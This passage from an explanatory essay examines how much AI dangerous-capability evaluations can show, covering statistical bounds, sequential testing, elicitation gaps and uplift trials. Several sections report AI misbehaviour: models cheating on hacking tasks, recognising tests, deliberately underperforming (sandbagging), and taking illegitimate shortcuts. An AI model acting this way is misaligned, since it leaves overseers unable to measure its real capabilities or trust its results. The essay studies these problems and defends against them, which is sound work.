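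Anterola and colleagues also propose an alarm based on this range. A model would need stronger safeguards if, after a number of runs fixed beforehand, the exact lower bound on its completion rate is above zero. Any success puts the bound above zero (for 1 success in 10 runs it is 0.3 percent), so one completion is enough to trigger the alarm. The outcome can therefore still depend on "a single noisy draw", which they used a lower bound to prevent. Requiring only one completion may be a good rule, but with 10 runs, a model whose true rate is 10 percent has a 35 percent chance of not triggering it.

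### Absence as a claim to test

A statistical test usually starts from the null hypothesis that there is nothing to find. Bilinski and Hatfield (2018), in *Seeking evidence of absence*, criticise researchers who test one of their modelling assumptions, fail to reject the hypothesis of "no violation", and then treat the assumption as confirmed. A small enough test will fail to reject almost any hypothesis, so it would be the same mistake to conclude from ten failed attacks that a model cannot succeed.

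In *When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?*, Bukkapatnam and Karuturi reverse the test by taking as their null hypothesis that the model's success rate is at or above a safety threshold, *p*₀. The developer has to reject this hypothesis to clear the model. The power of the test is the chance that it clears a model whose true success rate is below *p*₀.

With *p*₀ at 5 percent and only 10 trials, the power is zero. No result can clear any model, because even a perfect record of failure is too likely at a rate of 5 percent. With 59 trials a clean record suffices, but a single success spoils it. A model with a true rate of 1 percent, well under the threshold, would then pass little more than half the time. Allowing a few successes in a longer test raises the power while keeping the chance of wrongly clearing a 5 percent model below 5 percent:

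| Trials | Successes allowed | Chance of clearing a model with a true rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 59 | 0 | 55% |
| 93 | 1 | 76% |
| 124 | 2 | 87% |

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi applied their tests to published data and found that several widely cited negative results are underpowered at the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. The records on The Last Ones are also underpowered if the threshold is 5 percent. Even that may be too lenient for a single run, because an attacker who can try 10 times, with a 5 percent chance each time, has a 40 percent chance of at least one success.

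### Stopping early

Testers can save trials by checking the evidence as it comes in, but not with ordinary fixed-length tests. Suppose a tester checks after 59, 93 and 124 trials, and clears the model the first time it meets the standard in the table. A model with a true success rate of 5 percent then has three chances to pass, and its probability of passing is about 9 percent instead of 5.

The sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s, lets a tester check the results as often as they like. The tester chooses a dangerous success rate and a safe one, say 5 and 1 percent, and keeps a running likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the results so far under the safe rate divided by their probability under the dangerous rate. Each failure multiplies the ratio by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04. Each success multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2, and so cancels about 39 failures.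 If the tester clears the model only when the ratio reaches 20, they will clear a model that succeeds at the dangerous rate at most 5 percent of the time, however often they check. The tester usually also sets a lower limit, at which they give up on clearing the model.

A model that never succeeds reaches 20 after 73 trials, 41 percent fewer than the 124 in the last row of the table. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi report an average reduction of up to 40 percent when the capability is truly absent, compared with a fixed test that tolerates some successes. No valid procedure can clear a model at the 5 percent threshold in fewer than 59 trials, even if the model fails them all, because a dangerous model would still have more than a 5 percent chance of failing 58 in a row.

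Red-teamers, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, also change their methods as they learn, which breaks the assumption that every trial has the same success rate. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) presents tests that remain valid when auditors choose each attack based on the last and stop whenever they like. It uses two opposing null hypotheses, one that the model has no failure modes and the other that the auditor will find one. An audit can reject either hypothesis or end inconclusively. An inconclusive result is valuable for dangerous capabilities because a short search that finds nothing should not count as a pass.

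### Many capabilities at once

A developer tests for many capabilities, and each test brings its own chance of a wrong all-clear. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, works through the general case. With 20 independent tests at the 5 percent level, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64 percent. (The null hypothesis here is that the capability is present, so what statisticians call a false positive is a false negative about danger.)

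The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error among the tests. With 20 capabilities, each gets 0.05/20 = 0.0025, and the number of trials without a success needed to rule out a 5 percent success rate rises from 59 to 117 per capability. The number grows slowly after that, to 149 for 100 capabilities. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (2026) acknowledges that other corrections are more powerful but defends this one because it gives a valid interval for every quantity and combines easily with sequential monitoring. Both properties suit a developer who has to publish an upper bound for each capability. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also derive a Simes correction, which ranks the test results and applies the strictest threshold to the strongest one.

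Whether a developer needs to correct for running several tests depends on the decision. If it releases the model only when every capability passes, a model with a dangerous capability is released at most 5 percent of the time even without a correction, because failing one test blocks the release. Errors accumulate when each passed test leads to its own decision, for instance when the developer drops the biological safeguards after the biology test and the cyber safeguards after the cyber test.

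Colombi and colleagues study a related problem, in which each trial could reveal any of *M* behaviours and the analyst wants one upper bound for all those that never appeared. The Bonferroni version of the rule of three is

upper bound = log(*M* / 0.05) / *n*

with the natural logarithm. For 20 behaviours and 59 trials it is about 10 percent, twice the bound for a single behaviour. Correcting only for the behaviours that failed to appear looks reasonable but makes the bound unreliable, because the data have then chosen which behaviours to count. Colombi and colleagues also prove that when the list of behaviours has no end, no useful bound fixed in advance is valid in every case. They offer bounds that adapt to the data instead, under a mild condition on how common the behaviours are. A developer that cannot list every way of misusing its model is closer to this open-ended case.

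### Rare harms

Some harms matter at rates far below 5 percent. If people send a model a million dangerous requests and it gives real help with 0.01 percent of them, it helps 100 times. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) calculates how much a test with no successes can show about rates like these. Kaur's "evidential ceiling" is the largest factor by which one result can shift belief, given a fixed testing budget.

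Kaur compares two hypotheses, an elevated harm rate *pᵤ* and an acceptable rate *pₛ*. The likelihood ratio of a clean result is

[(1 − *pᵤ*) / (1 − *pₛ*)]^*n*

This ratio is the inverse of the sequential test's, so a smaller number is stronger evidence of safety. By Bayes' rule, multiplying the prior odds that the model has the elevated rate by this ratio gives the updated odds. AdvBench, a public set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If the elevated rate is 0.1 percent and the acceptable rate is 0.05 percent, a clean result on AdvBench has a ratio of 0.77. Someone who thought the two hypotheses equally likely before the test should then lower the probability of the elevated rate from 50 to 44 percent.

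The ratio moves towards 1 as the harm gets rarer because both hypotheses then predict the same result. A model with an elevated rate of 0.01 percent would give no harmful responses to 520 prompts 95 percent of the time, and a model with half that rate would do so 97 percent of the time. Passing is therefore almost no evidence that a model has the lower rate.

Turned round, the formula gives the number of clean trials required for a stated amount of evidence. Kaur's figures, with the acceptable rate again set at half the elevated one, are:

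| What a clean result achieves | Elevated rate 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 0.001% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves the odds of elevated risk | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 | 138,629 |
| Would occur less than 5% of the time at the elevated rate | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 | 299,572 |
| Cuts the odds tenfold | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 | 460,514 |
| Cuts the odds a hundredfold | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 | 921,028 |

The row containing 299 uses the same calculation that gave 59 trials for a 5 percent rate, and it requires no assumption about the acceptable rate. Existing question sets are large enough to test for a 1 percent rate, and Kaur argues against critics who dismiss safety benchmarks altogether. A result with no harmful responses on AdvBench would cut the odds of a 1 percent harm rate almost fourteenfold. Testing for a 0.01 percent rate requires about 30,000 trials, but the largest of the eight suites Kaur reviewed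 has 2,100 questions.

Kaur takes 100,000 independent trials as the feasible maximum, and even that many could not halve the odds for rates below about 0.0014 percent. That ceiling may be too low for short prompts with automatic scoring, although writing 100,000 truly independent prompts would be hard. It is far too high for long agent tasks, since 30,000 trials would cost about $5 million at the price of the Zero Energy runs.

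At a 1 percent harm rate and 520 prompts, Kaur finds that getting no harmful answers provides 1.4 times as much evidence as getting one. Both results point towards safety. An elevated-risk model would be expected to give about five harmful answers and an acceptable one between two and three, so even a single harmful answer is evidence of safety, as Kaur notes. At harm rates below about 0.13 percent, a single harmful answer points to danger, and it is stronger evidence than getting no harmful answers.

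### Failures at every milestone

Testers can assess smaller probabilities of success by splitting a long task into milestones and starting the model at each one. Phuong and colleagues did this in 2024 with Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra. On one four-milestone task, both models failed all 10 runs from every starting point. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) works out what testers can conclude from such results.

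If the success rate at each milestone were 8.8 percent, 40 runs at a milestone would all fail only 2.5 percent of the time. Forty failures on the complete task would have ruled out only success rates above 8.8 percent. With four milestones, the testers can multiply the rates, so the probability of succeeding at all four is 0.088^4, or about 1 in 17,000.

An attacker can try again, however, and the risk then depends on how much progress a failed attempt loses. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues use the record to calculate how many attempts at single milestones a model could make before its chance of finishing the task could exceed 1 percent. The number is at least 169 if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, and 10 if the model keeps each milestone it has passed. An intruder who has stolen a password usually still has it after the next step fails, so the lower figure seems nearer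 the truth for hacking, unless defenders notice the intrusion and undo it.

The multiplication also assumes that a model succeeds at least as often from a prepared starting point as from the positions it reaches by itself, whatever happened earlier in the attempt. The test cannot check this. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues (2024), who found that milestone-based estimates can understate success on the whole task. The calculation can also be wrong when success at different steps has a shared cause. If one insight unlocks every step, and the model has it in 9 percent of its attempts at the whole task, the chance of finishing is 9 percent, not 1 in 17,000.

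### Positive controls

A test needs few trials if capable models nearly always succeed at it and incapable ones nearly always fail. Kaur writes *q*₁ for the chance that the procedure brings out the harm when risk is elevated and *q*₀ for the chance when it is acceptable. The likelihood ratio of a clean result becomes

[(1 − *q*₁) / (1 − *q*₀)]^*n*

With *q*₁ at 90 percent and *q*₀ at 10 percent, one clean trial has a ratio of 0.1/0.9, or 1/9. A question set with an elevated harm rate of 0.1 percent would need about 4,400 prompts to match it. Three such trials bring the ratio to about 1/700. Even with a high *q*₁, a clean trial is weak evidence if *q*₀ is also high. With rates of 90 and 85 percent, five clean trials give a ratio of only about 1/8, which is less evidence than one clean trial gives at 90 and 10 percent. Readers need both rates to weigh a null result, so it isn't enough for developers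 to report only how often their attacks succeed.

For tests of capability, *q*₀ is often close to zero, because a model that cannot break into a network will not do so by luck. That leaves *q*₁ unknown, and measuring it requires a positive control, which is a model known to have the capability. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models but almost never report how often their tests detect the capability in them.

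After early null results, The Last Ones now has something like a positive control, because the newer version of Mythos Preview finished it in 6 of 10 runs. A model with a 60 percent success rate would fail all 10 runs only about once in 10,000 tests, so Opus 4.6's 10 failures are strong evidence that it was less capable than Mythos Preview on this network. They are weaker evidence that it was behind GPT-5.5, since a model with GPT-5.5's reported success rate of 20 to 30 percent would fail 10 straight runs between 3 and 11 percent of the time. Ten failures are too few to show that Opus 4.6's success rate was below 5 percent.

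The zero-success formula also gives the control's sampling error. If a reference model succeeds 10 times out of 10, the 95 percent lower bound on *q*₁ is 0.05^0.1, or 74 percent. With that bound and a *q*₀ of zero, each trial the new model fails multiplies the odds that it has the capability by 0.26, and three failures multiply them by about 0.017. A very strong reference model will pass almost any test, so using one makes the test look more sensitive than it is to a model just over the threshold. The control also fails if the new model, unlike the reference, recognises the test and holds back, which the next section discusses.

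### Independent trials and realistic prompts

When test prompts are clustered, a model is more likely to produce no harmful responses by chance. Suppose 300 prompts come in 30 families of 10 paraphrases, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family. Under the beta-binomial model that Kaur recommends for such data, a model with a harm rate of 1 percent has a 12 percent chance of producing no harmful responses, compared with 5 percent if the prompts were independent. It would take 43 such families to bring the chance back down to 5 percent. Adaptive attacks are an extreme case of clustering. An expert who sends a hundred messages, each building on the last reply, has run one trial, and repeating it means starting over with a different expert or random seed. Kaur considers counting the messages as separate trials to be the most likely misuse of the method.

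The harm rates in Kaur's table are assumptions too. Nobody has good measurements of how often a given model would help with a biological weapon, so a developer cannot tell which column applies. The zero-success bound requires no assumed rate, but it applies only to the kind of trial that the testers ran.

Those trials may differ greatly from real use. Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real user queries and found the benchmark prompts about three times as similar to one another as to the queries. But the queries came mostly from ordinary users, so the comparison does not show how much the benchmarks differ from what attackers would write. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks that would answer that question.

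More trials of the same kind cannot close that gap. *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests* (Wu, Sima and Szpankowski, 2026) proves that when environments have nothing in common, estimating performance in all of them takes about as many trials as testing each one separately. If the environments overlap enough for one set of test cases to cover them all reasonably well, the number of trials grows only with the logarithm of the number of environments. The paper also shows that establishing that a model never fails on any input is even harder. All its failures may be on a few inputs, so testers may have to try a large share of all possible inputs unless they know something about the model's structure.

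## How far can an evaluation understate what a model can do?

More trials give a more precise estimate of how a model performs under the testers' conditions, but they can't show how much better it would do with the better tools or bigger budget that attackers may have. None of the models that AISI tested on The Last Ones could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes). With a larger budget, the newer version of Mythos Preview finished 6 of 10 runs. If testers had instead run it 59 times with a limit of 10 million tokens and it had failed every time, the formula for zero successes would have put its success rate below 5 percent, which would be correct for that limit but not for the larger budget.

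A measured capability is a lower bound on what a model can do. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, argue that a model that succeeds at a task can clearly do it, but that failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because testers have no principled way to tell whether they have brought out the model's best performance. The difference between measured performance and the best possible performance is called the elicitation gap. For misuse, what matters is the best performance human attackers could get from the model, which may be lower than the best possible.

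An evaluation result is a lower bound on what a model can do only if the model's successes are genuine. All five frontier models that AISI checked for cheating on hacking tasks had cheated, as Constantin (2026) reports in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*.

### Weak elicitation

The largest improvement Barnett and Thiergart cite came from new scaffolding, the software that gives a model tools and organises its work. On the CyberSecEval 2 benchmark, GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited 5 percent of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory flaw. With scaffolding from the Naptime project, the same model exploited 71 percent in a single attempt and 100 percent when it could try several times.

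GPT-4 Turbo is now an old model, and newer ones may depend less on scaffolding because developers train them to work as agents. Barnett and Thiergart thought this change possible but very uncertain. Scaffolding still matters, though, and AISI's trends report describes it as a key factor in advancing the frontier, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report*.

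To assess misuse, testers need a setup at least as good as any attacker's. Their advantages include access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to fine-tune it (train it further) on the dangerous task. Attackers gain the same advantages if the model's weights are published or stolen, and a state's hackers may have more expertise than the testers. Under one company's safety framework, testers should scale their effort to the resources of the attackers the company is concerned about. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), a review of such policies, gave the framework 75 percent on this criterion and called for more detail on the resources it assumes attackers have.

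### Limited computing budget

Testers cap the number of tokens or steps in each run to control costs. The cap used to matter little because models got stuck early and wasted any extra budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that this changed with models released from November 2025. AISI and Irregular each ran their own private hacking tasks with much larger limits and found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual budget. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens.

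AISI found that the success rate rises roughly with the logarithm of the token budget, so each doubling adds about the same number of percentage points. In its example, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30 percent of the time with 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If the threshold were 20 percent, the model would be below it with the smaller budget and above it with the larger one.

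Performance on The Last Ones also depends heavily on the token budget. Folkerts and colleagues (2026) found that raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59 percent, with no plateau. The number of tokens a model needs for a task grows with the time a skilled person would take. AISI's *More compute, more capability* estimates that a one-minute task takes thousands of tokens, an hour-long task millions and a week-long task billions. A single token cap therefore limits performance most on long tasks like The Last Ones, and long tasks are often the ones that matter most for a threshold.

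For the best models, AISI's estimate of the 80 percent time horizon rises from about 2 hours to about 14 when the token limit goes from 2.5 million to 50 million. Newer models gain more from the extra budget, so progress also looks faster at the higher limit. For models released over the past year, the trend is about 60 percent steeper. At that rate, a doubling time of five months at the lower limit would become about three months at the higher one.

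The effect is smaller in some other fields. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25 percent, but on HealthBench, a medical test, every model's score levelled off within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most where a model can check its own work, for instance by running code. The hacking results are a poor guide to biology, where a model often cannot check whether its advice would work.

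### Test recognition and underperformance

A model may recognise that it is being tested and behave differently. It may also deliberately perform below its ability, which researchers call sandbagging. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 risk report acknowledges that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe, and that they could underperform on dangerous-capability assessments, either because a person told them to or by their own choice.

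AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that allow people to oversee AI systems are weakening. The technical report behind it, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), says some are weakening faster than AISI expected. In 96 percent of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

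That figure does not show how much the model's score changed. Suppose a model recognises a test in a share *a* of its runs and withholds its ability in a share *w* of those. Then

measured success rate = true success rate × (1 − *a* × *w*)

If the true rate is 50 percent and *a* is 96 percent, the measured rate is about 48 percent when *w* is 5 percent and 26 percent when *w* is 50 percent. Developers publish much more about *a* than about *w*.

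Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2, its published account of the model's tests, describes an automated audit of the model's behaviour. In 43 percent of the audit transcripts, signals inside the model suggested that awareness of being tested had shaped a real choice, compared with 32 to 36 percent for three earlier models. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that the card gives little or no indication of the effect's direction or size. The objection is fair, and it applies more strongly to capability scores, because the audit examined how the model behaves, not how much it can do. According to *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*, the outside tester Apollo Research cited test awareness as a reason it could not properly assess the alignment of Claude Opus 4.6.

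Recognizing a test can raise or lower a model's results. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared how six OpenAI models did in a safety test and in similar real use. All six did worse in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The test measured whether models respect warnings. They did so in 61 percent of the runs in which they correctly guessed the test's purpose, and in 23 percent of those in which they thought it was testing the opposite. Telling the models only that they were in a test did not change their performance significantly, but also telling them a right or wrong purpose changed it substantially.

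Telling a model that a task measures its behaviour may affect some models more than others. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) added one line to a task saying that the task measured behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 then took an illegitimate shortcut in 7 percent of runs, down from 34 percent, while Fable 5.1's rate barely changed. peralice calls the work very tentative, and it covers a single environment, but it gives developers a reason to measure the effect again for each new model.

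Neither experiment measured dangerous capabilities. A model that mistakes a hacking test for a test of restraint might well score too low, but results about warnings or shortcuts don't show by how much.

### Improvement after release

A pre-release test reflects the tools and prices available at the time. Later tools can raise a model's score, as in the Naptime result, where it rose from 5 to 71 percent without any change to the model. Computing also gets cheaper. AISI's runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 each on average, and the most expensive cost less than $60. If the price per token fell tenfold, the same money would buy 500 million tokens, or 3.3 more doublings. In AISI's example, this would raise the success rate from 30 to about 48 percent if the trend continued.

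The gap between a model's measured and actual capability can grow most when its weights are published. Anterola and colleagues point out that users can fine-tune these models, remove their safety layers and build them into autonomous tools. Any developer can repeat its tests as tools improve, but only one that keeps the model on its own servers can tighten the safeguards if the score rises.

### Measuring the gap

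The simplest check is to plot the success rate against the budget. If the curve is still rising at the end of the test, its slope gives an estimate of how much higher the rate would go with a larger budget. For example, if the last doubling added 5 points, an attacker with four times the testers' budget, which is two more doublings, would gain about 10 more. AISI is trying to define a minimum informative budget, at which a model's results have stopped improving, and to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones. Forecasting is still an open problem, and a flat curve rules out only a shortage of budget, because a model that has poor tools or is deliberately underperforming could also produce one.

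Irregular proposes a related measure, cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. It is high at small budgets because few runs succeed, falls as the budget grows, and rises again once the extra money mostly prolongs failed runs. The lowest point is the most economical budget, but testers should not treat it as the model's limit, because an attacker with a valuable target might pay more per success for a better chance of breaking in.

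Testers can also fine-tune a copy of the model to do the task and compare it with the original. If the original succeeds in 30 percent of runs and the trained copy in 45, the original's score is at least 15 points below what the model can do with training. Some of the gain may be a new skill learned in training, so the comparison can overstate what the original could already do. This matters less if attackers could do the same training. Barnett and Thiergart see a more serious limit, which is that fine-tuning works where people can supply examples, such as known software flaws, but testers cannot supply examples of attacks that nobody has thought of.

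Another check for deliberate underperformance adds random noise to a model's weights, which should normally lower its score. If the score rises instead, the noise may have disrupted the underperformance more than the skill, according to *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026). A higher score is evidence of hidden ability, but the absence of a rise is only weak evidence against it unless the method has worked on a model known to be underperforming (a positive control).

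Independent teams can show how much a score depends on who runs the test. If three teams test the same model on the same tasks and get 20, 25 and 45 percent, the first team's result was at least 25 points too low, provided that the successes were genuine and the difference wasn't due to chance. Agreement is less informative if all the teams used similar tools and budgets. AISI and Irregular reached the same conclusion about budgets using different tasks, so the finding is unlikely to be specific to one set of tasks. Outside teams also need enough access. METR judged it unlikely that Mythos 5.2 could fully automate Anthropic's AI research, but thezvi, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, suspects from the wording that METR could run only a few tests.

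### How gaps in testing delay detection

When tests persistently underestimate a series of models, developers notice late that a threshold has been crossed. *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2024) models this mathematically. It places danger on a single scale, here from 0 to 10, and takes the highest level that any test detects as the estimate. In this model, a test for a level above the AI system's true level never detects danger at that level, so the estimate can be too low but never too high.

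A detection rate, *k*, describes how well tests cover each part of the scale. If *k* is the same everywhere, the chance that the estimate falls short of the true level by more than a distance *d* is e^(−*kd*), for any *d* smaller than the true level *y*. Adding up these chances over all distances from 0 to *y* gives

average shortfall = (1 − e^(−*ky*)) / *k*

As *y* grows, the shortfall approaches 1/*k*, where *k* is the detection rate. The limit is 0.5 for a detection rate of 2 and 2 for a rate of 0.5.

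In this example, the threshold is level 5 and danger rises by one level per period. The table compares consistent testing with testing that becomes sparser above level 6, where the detection rate drops to 0.1. The last column shows the chance that testers still have not noticed that danger crossed the threshold when it reaches level 10.

| Detection rate | Average delay, if noticed | Chance of missing the crossing |
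|---|---|---|
| 2 throughout | 0.50 periods | less than 0.01% |
| 0.5 throughout | 1.55 periods | 8% |
| 2, then 0.1 above level 6 | 0.47 periods | 9% |
| 0.5, then 0.1 above level 6 | 1.27 periods | 41% |

The 41 percent comes from one level at a rate of 0.5 and four levels at 0.1, which gives e^(−0.5 − 0.4). The average delay is shorter when testing becomes sparser only because it excludes the crossings that testers miss. Moving the threshold up to level 8, where tests are sparse, raises the chance of missing a crossing to 82 percent in both of the last two rows. If there were no tests between levels 5 and 7, nobody could notice a crossing at level 5 for at least two periods.

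Real test sets become sparse in the same way. AISI, for example, has too few long hacking tasks. Bova and colleagues expect competition to make this worse, because developers under pressure to release quickly will put less into new tests. They recommend splitting a limited budget between tests near the current frontier and tests for more severe dangers. The shortfall grows if evaluators test only near the frontier, but they would miss the trend towards the threshold if they tested only around it.

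The numbers are illustrative. Bova and colleagues found it difficult to infer detection rates from evaluations by METR and Apollo Research. They also assume no false alarms, which the cheating on AISI's tasks contradicts. The model probably also overstates the benefit of adding tests. In its equations, every new test is another chance to catch the danger, but tests that share the same low budget or poor scaffolding are likely to miss it together.

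### Adding a bias term

An analyst can include the elicitation gap in the estimate as a bias term, with a prior that describes how large it might be. For success rates, it is convenient to work with the odds of success, because multiplying the odds can never push the rate above 100 percent:

true odds = measured odds × *B*

Here *B* is 1 if the test found the model's full capability and larger if it did not. In AISI's example, a bigger budget raises success from 5 to 30 percent, which corresponds to a *B* of about 8. GPT-4 Turbo's improvement from 5 to 71 percent corresponds to a *B* of about 47.

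Suppose a model succeeds in 20 of 100 independent runs and the threshold is 50 percent. The exact 95 percent interval runs from 13 to 29 percent, so the model appears to be safely below the threshold. Suppose also that the analyst gives a 40 percent probability to *B* = 1, 40 percent to *B* = 2 and 20 percent to *B* = 8. Multiplying the measured odds of 0.25 by these values gives odds that correspond to true success rates of 20, 33 and 67 percent. Only the last rate is above the threshold, so the probability that the model is above it is about 20 percent. Running the test 10,000 times would narrow the interval to about 19 to 21 percent, but the probability of being above the threshold would stay at 20 percent.

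This 20 percent is a guess that comes straight from the analyst's prior. An analyst who gave *B* = 8 only a 5 percent probability would have reported 5 percent. A developer eager to release could choose a small *B*, and a critic a large one. But leaving the term out is also a guess, because it assumes with complete certainty that *B* is exactly 1. That assumption is hard to defend when larger budgets and better scaffolding have repeatedly raised scores. Barnett and Thiergart argue for stating and justifying such assumptions openly, so that others can challenge them.

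The objection is a good reason not to publish the 20 percent alone. The analyst can also report how large *B* would have to be to change the conclusion, which requires no prior. Here the odds would have to rise from 0.25 to 1, so the model is below the threshold unless better elicitation would multiply its odds by at least 4. A developer can test this by giving the model a bigger budget, better tools or further training. If the odds double under the stronger setup, the measured rate becomes 33 percent, and elicitation would have to improve enough to double them again for the model to reach the threshold.

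## How uncertain are trials of human uplift?

Researchers use human uplift trials to measure how much a model helps people, because even a correct estimate of what the model can do by itself does not show this. The trials are so slow and expensive that most have few participants. The largest laboratory trial published by February 2026 could not distinguish a doubling of novices' success rate from no effect.

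### Design and measures

In the usual design, researchers randomly assign participants to two groups. The model group can use the internet and one or more AI models, and the control group can use only the internet. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in skill and motivation, so a difference too large to be chance probably comes from the model. Everyone attempts the same harmless task, which resembles part of an attack. Graders score the results without knowing who had the model (blinded grading). Participants inevitably know whether they have the model, and their expectations may affect how hard they work.

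Anthropic gave its control groups internet access because it wanted to compare its models with the most easily accessible alternative. But search engines now show AI-written answers, so researchers have to block those for the control group. The comparison therefore measures the total help AI gives, not what a new release adds to the models already on the market. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends a third condition in which the model does the task alone. This condition shows whether people contribute anything or only pass on the model's answers.

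*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids *uplift* as a main term because the word doesn't specify the study design, the quantity to estimate, or the direction of the effect. Researchers use several quantities, which can differ a lot. Suppose 10 percent of the control group and 20 percent of the model group complete a task. The difference is 10 percentage points. The risk ratio, which is the model group's success rate divided by the control group's, is 2. The odds ratio, which compares successes per failure, is (20/80) / (10/90) = 2.25. If the rates were 40 and 80 percent, the risk ratio would still be 2, but the difference would be 40 points and the odds ratio 6. For question sets, researchers can divide the model group's average score by the control group's to get an accuracy ratio.

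Vaccaro and colleagues prefer a ratio because it allows comparisons between tasks with different scoring. For estimating harm, though, the difference in success rates matters more. If 1,000 people attempt the task, a risk ratio of 2 means 100 extra successes in the first example and 400 in the second.

A ratio is also a problem when nobody in the control group succeeds, because it is then infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny. In a small trial, that sign would be unreliable. If none of 76 control participants succeeded and one of 77 with the model did, the ratio would be infinite because of one person's success. By the formula for zero successes, the control group's true success rate could still be as high as 4 percent.

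### A laboratory trial with nine successes

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the research organisation Active Site ran from June to August 2025. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to a model group (77 people) or a control group (76). Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Working alone with harmless materials, they attempted five tasks that together model producing a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff told them what to achieve but not how, and allowed unlimited attempts. The model group could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

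The blinding was unusually careful. Two couriers who had no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the staff who tested them did not know which group each sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome before the trial and the statistical plan before they learned who was in which group, so they had little freedom to pick a favourable analysis.

The main outcome was whether participants completed the three central tasks. In the model group, 4 of 77 people did (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of 76 in the control group (6.6 percent). The risk ratio is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. Two more successes in the model group would have given it the higher completion rate.

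The interval is wide because so few people succeeded. Statisticians usually calculate it on a logarithmic scale:

standard error of log(risk ratio) = √(1/*a* − 1/*n*₁ + 1/*b* − 1/*n*₂)

where *a* and *b* are the numbers of successes and *n*₁ and *n*₂ the sizes of the groups. Here it is √(0.250 − 0.013 + 0.200 − 0.013), or about 0.65, and nearly all of that comes from the 4 and the 5. The interval runs from 0.79 divided by e^(1.96 × 0.65) to 0.79 multiplied by it, or about 0.22 to 2.8. Hong and colleagues used a method better suited to small counts and got a slightly narrower range. If the control group's rate of 6.6 percent were exact, the true rate with models could be anywhere from 1.6 to 17 percent.

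Other results in the trial favour the models. In the cell culture task, 69 percent of the model group succeeded, compared with 55 percent of the control group, a difference that just misses significance (p = 0.059). Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the rates were 80 and 62.5 percent, and the difference was significant (p = 0.025). This second comparison is weaker evidence than it looks, because people dropped out after random assignment, which may have left the groups no longer comparable, and because Hong and colleagues did not correct for testing four tasks separately. The model group was also ahead at 21 of 22 recorded steps, but these results, like those for the steps of The Last Ones, are not independent.

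In a later analysis that they had not planned, Hong and colleagues fitted a hierarchical model, the kind used to pool test scores, to all five tasks. It gave a risk ratio of 1.42 for a typical task of this sort, with a 95 percent credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62, and a probability of about 86 percent that models help at all. (The matching upper limits of 2.62 are a coincidence.) The 1.42 is not a corrected estimate for the main outcome. For the three central tasks together, the same analysis gave a risk ratio of 1.32, with an interval from 0.69 to 2.35.

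The estimate probably rose above 1 because the cell culture task, with 95 successes, provided much more information than the nine completions. Pooling the tasks is reasonable if models help about equally with each, but the participants' chat records suggest that they don't. The models gave people usable step-by-step instructions for cell culture but often gave them wrong sequences and materials for cloning. Pooling may therefore overstate how much the models helped with cloning.

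### How many participants a trial needs

The task was harder than Hong and colleagues expected when they designed the trial. Based on pilot simulations, they expected 18.8 percent of the control group and 40.4 percent of the model group to finish. At those rates, about 75 people per group would have been enough. Subject experts and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) were also too optimistic, predicting 12 and 27 percent.

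In an uplift trial, power is the chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. The number of participants needed in each group is approximately

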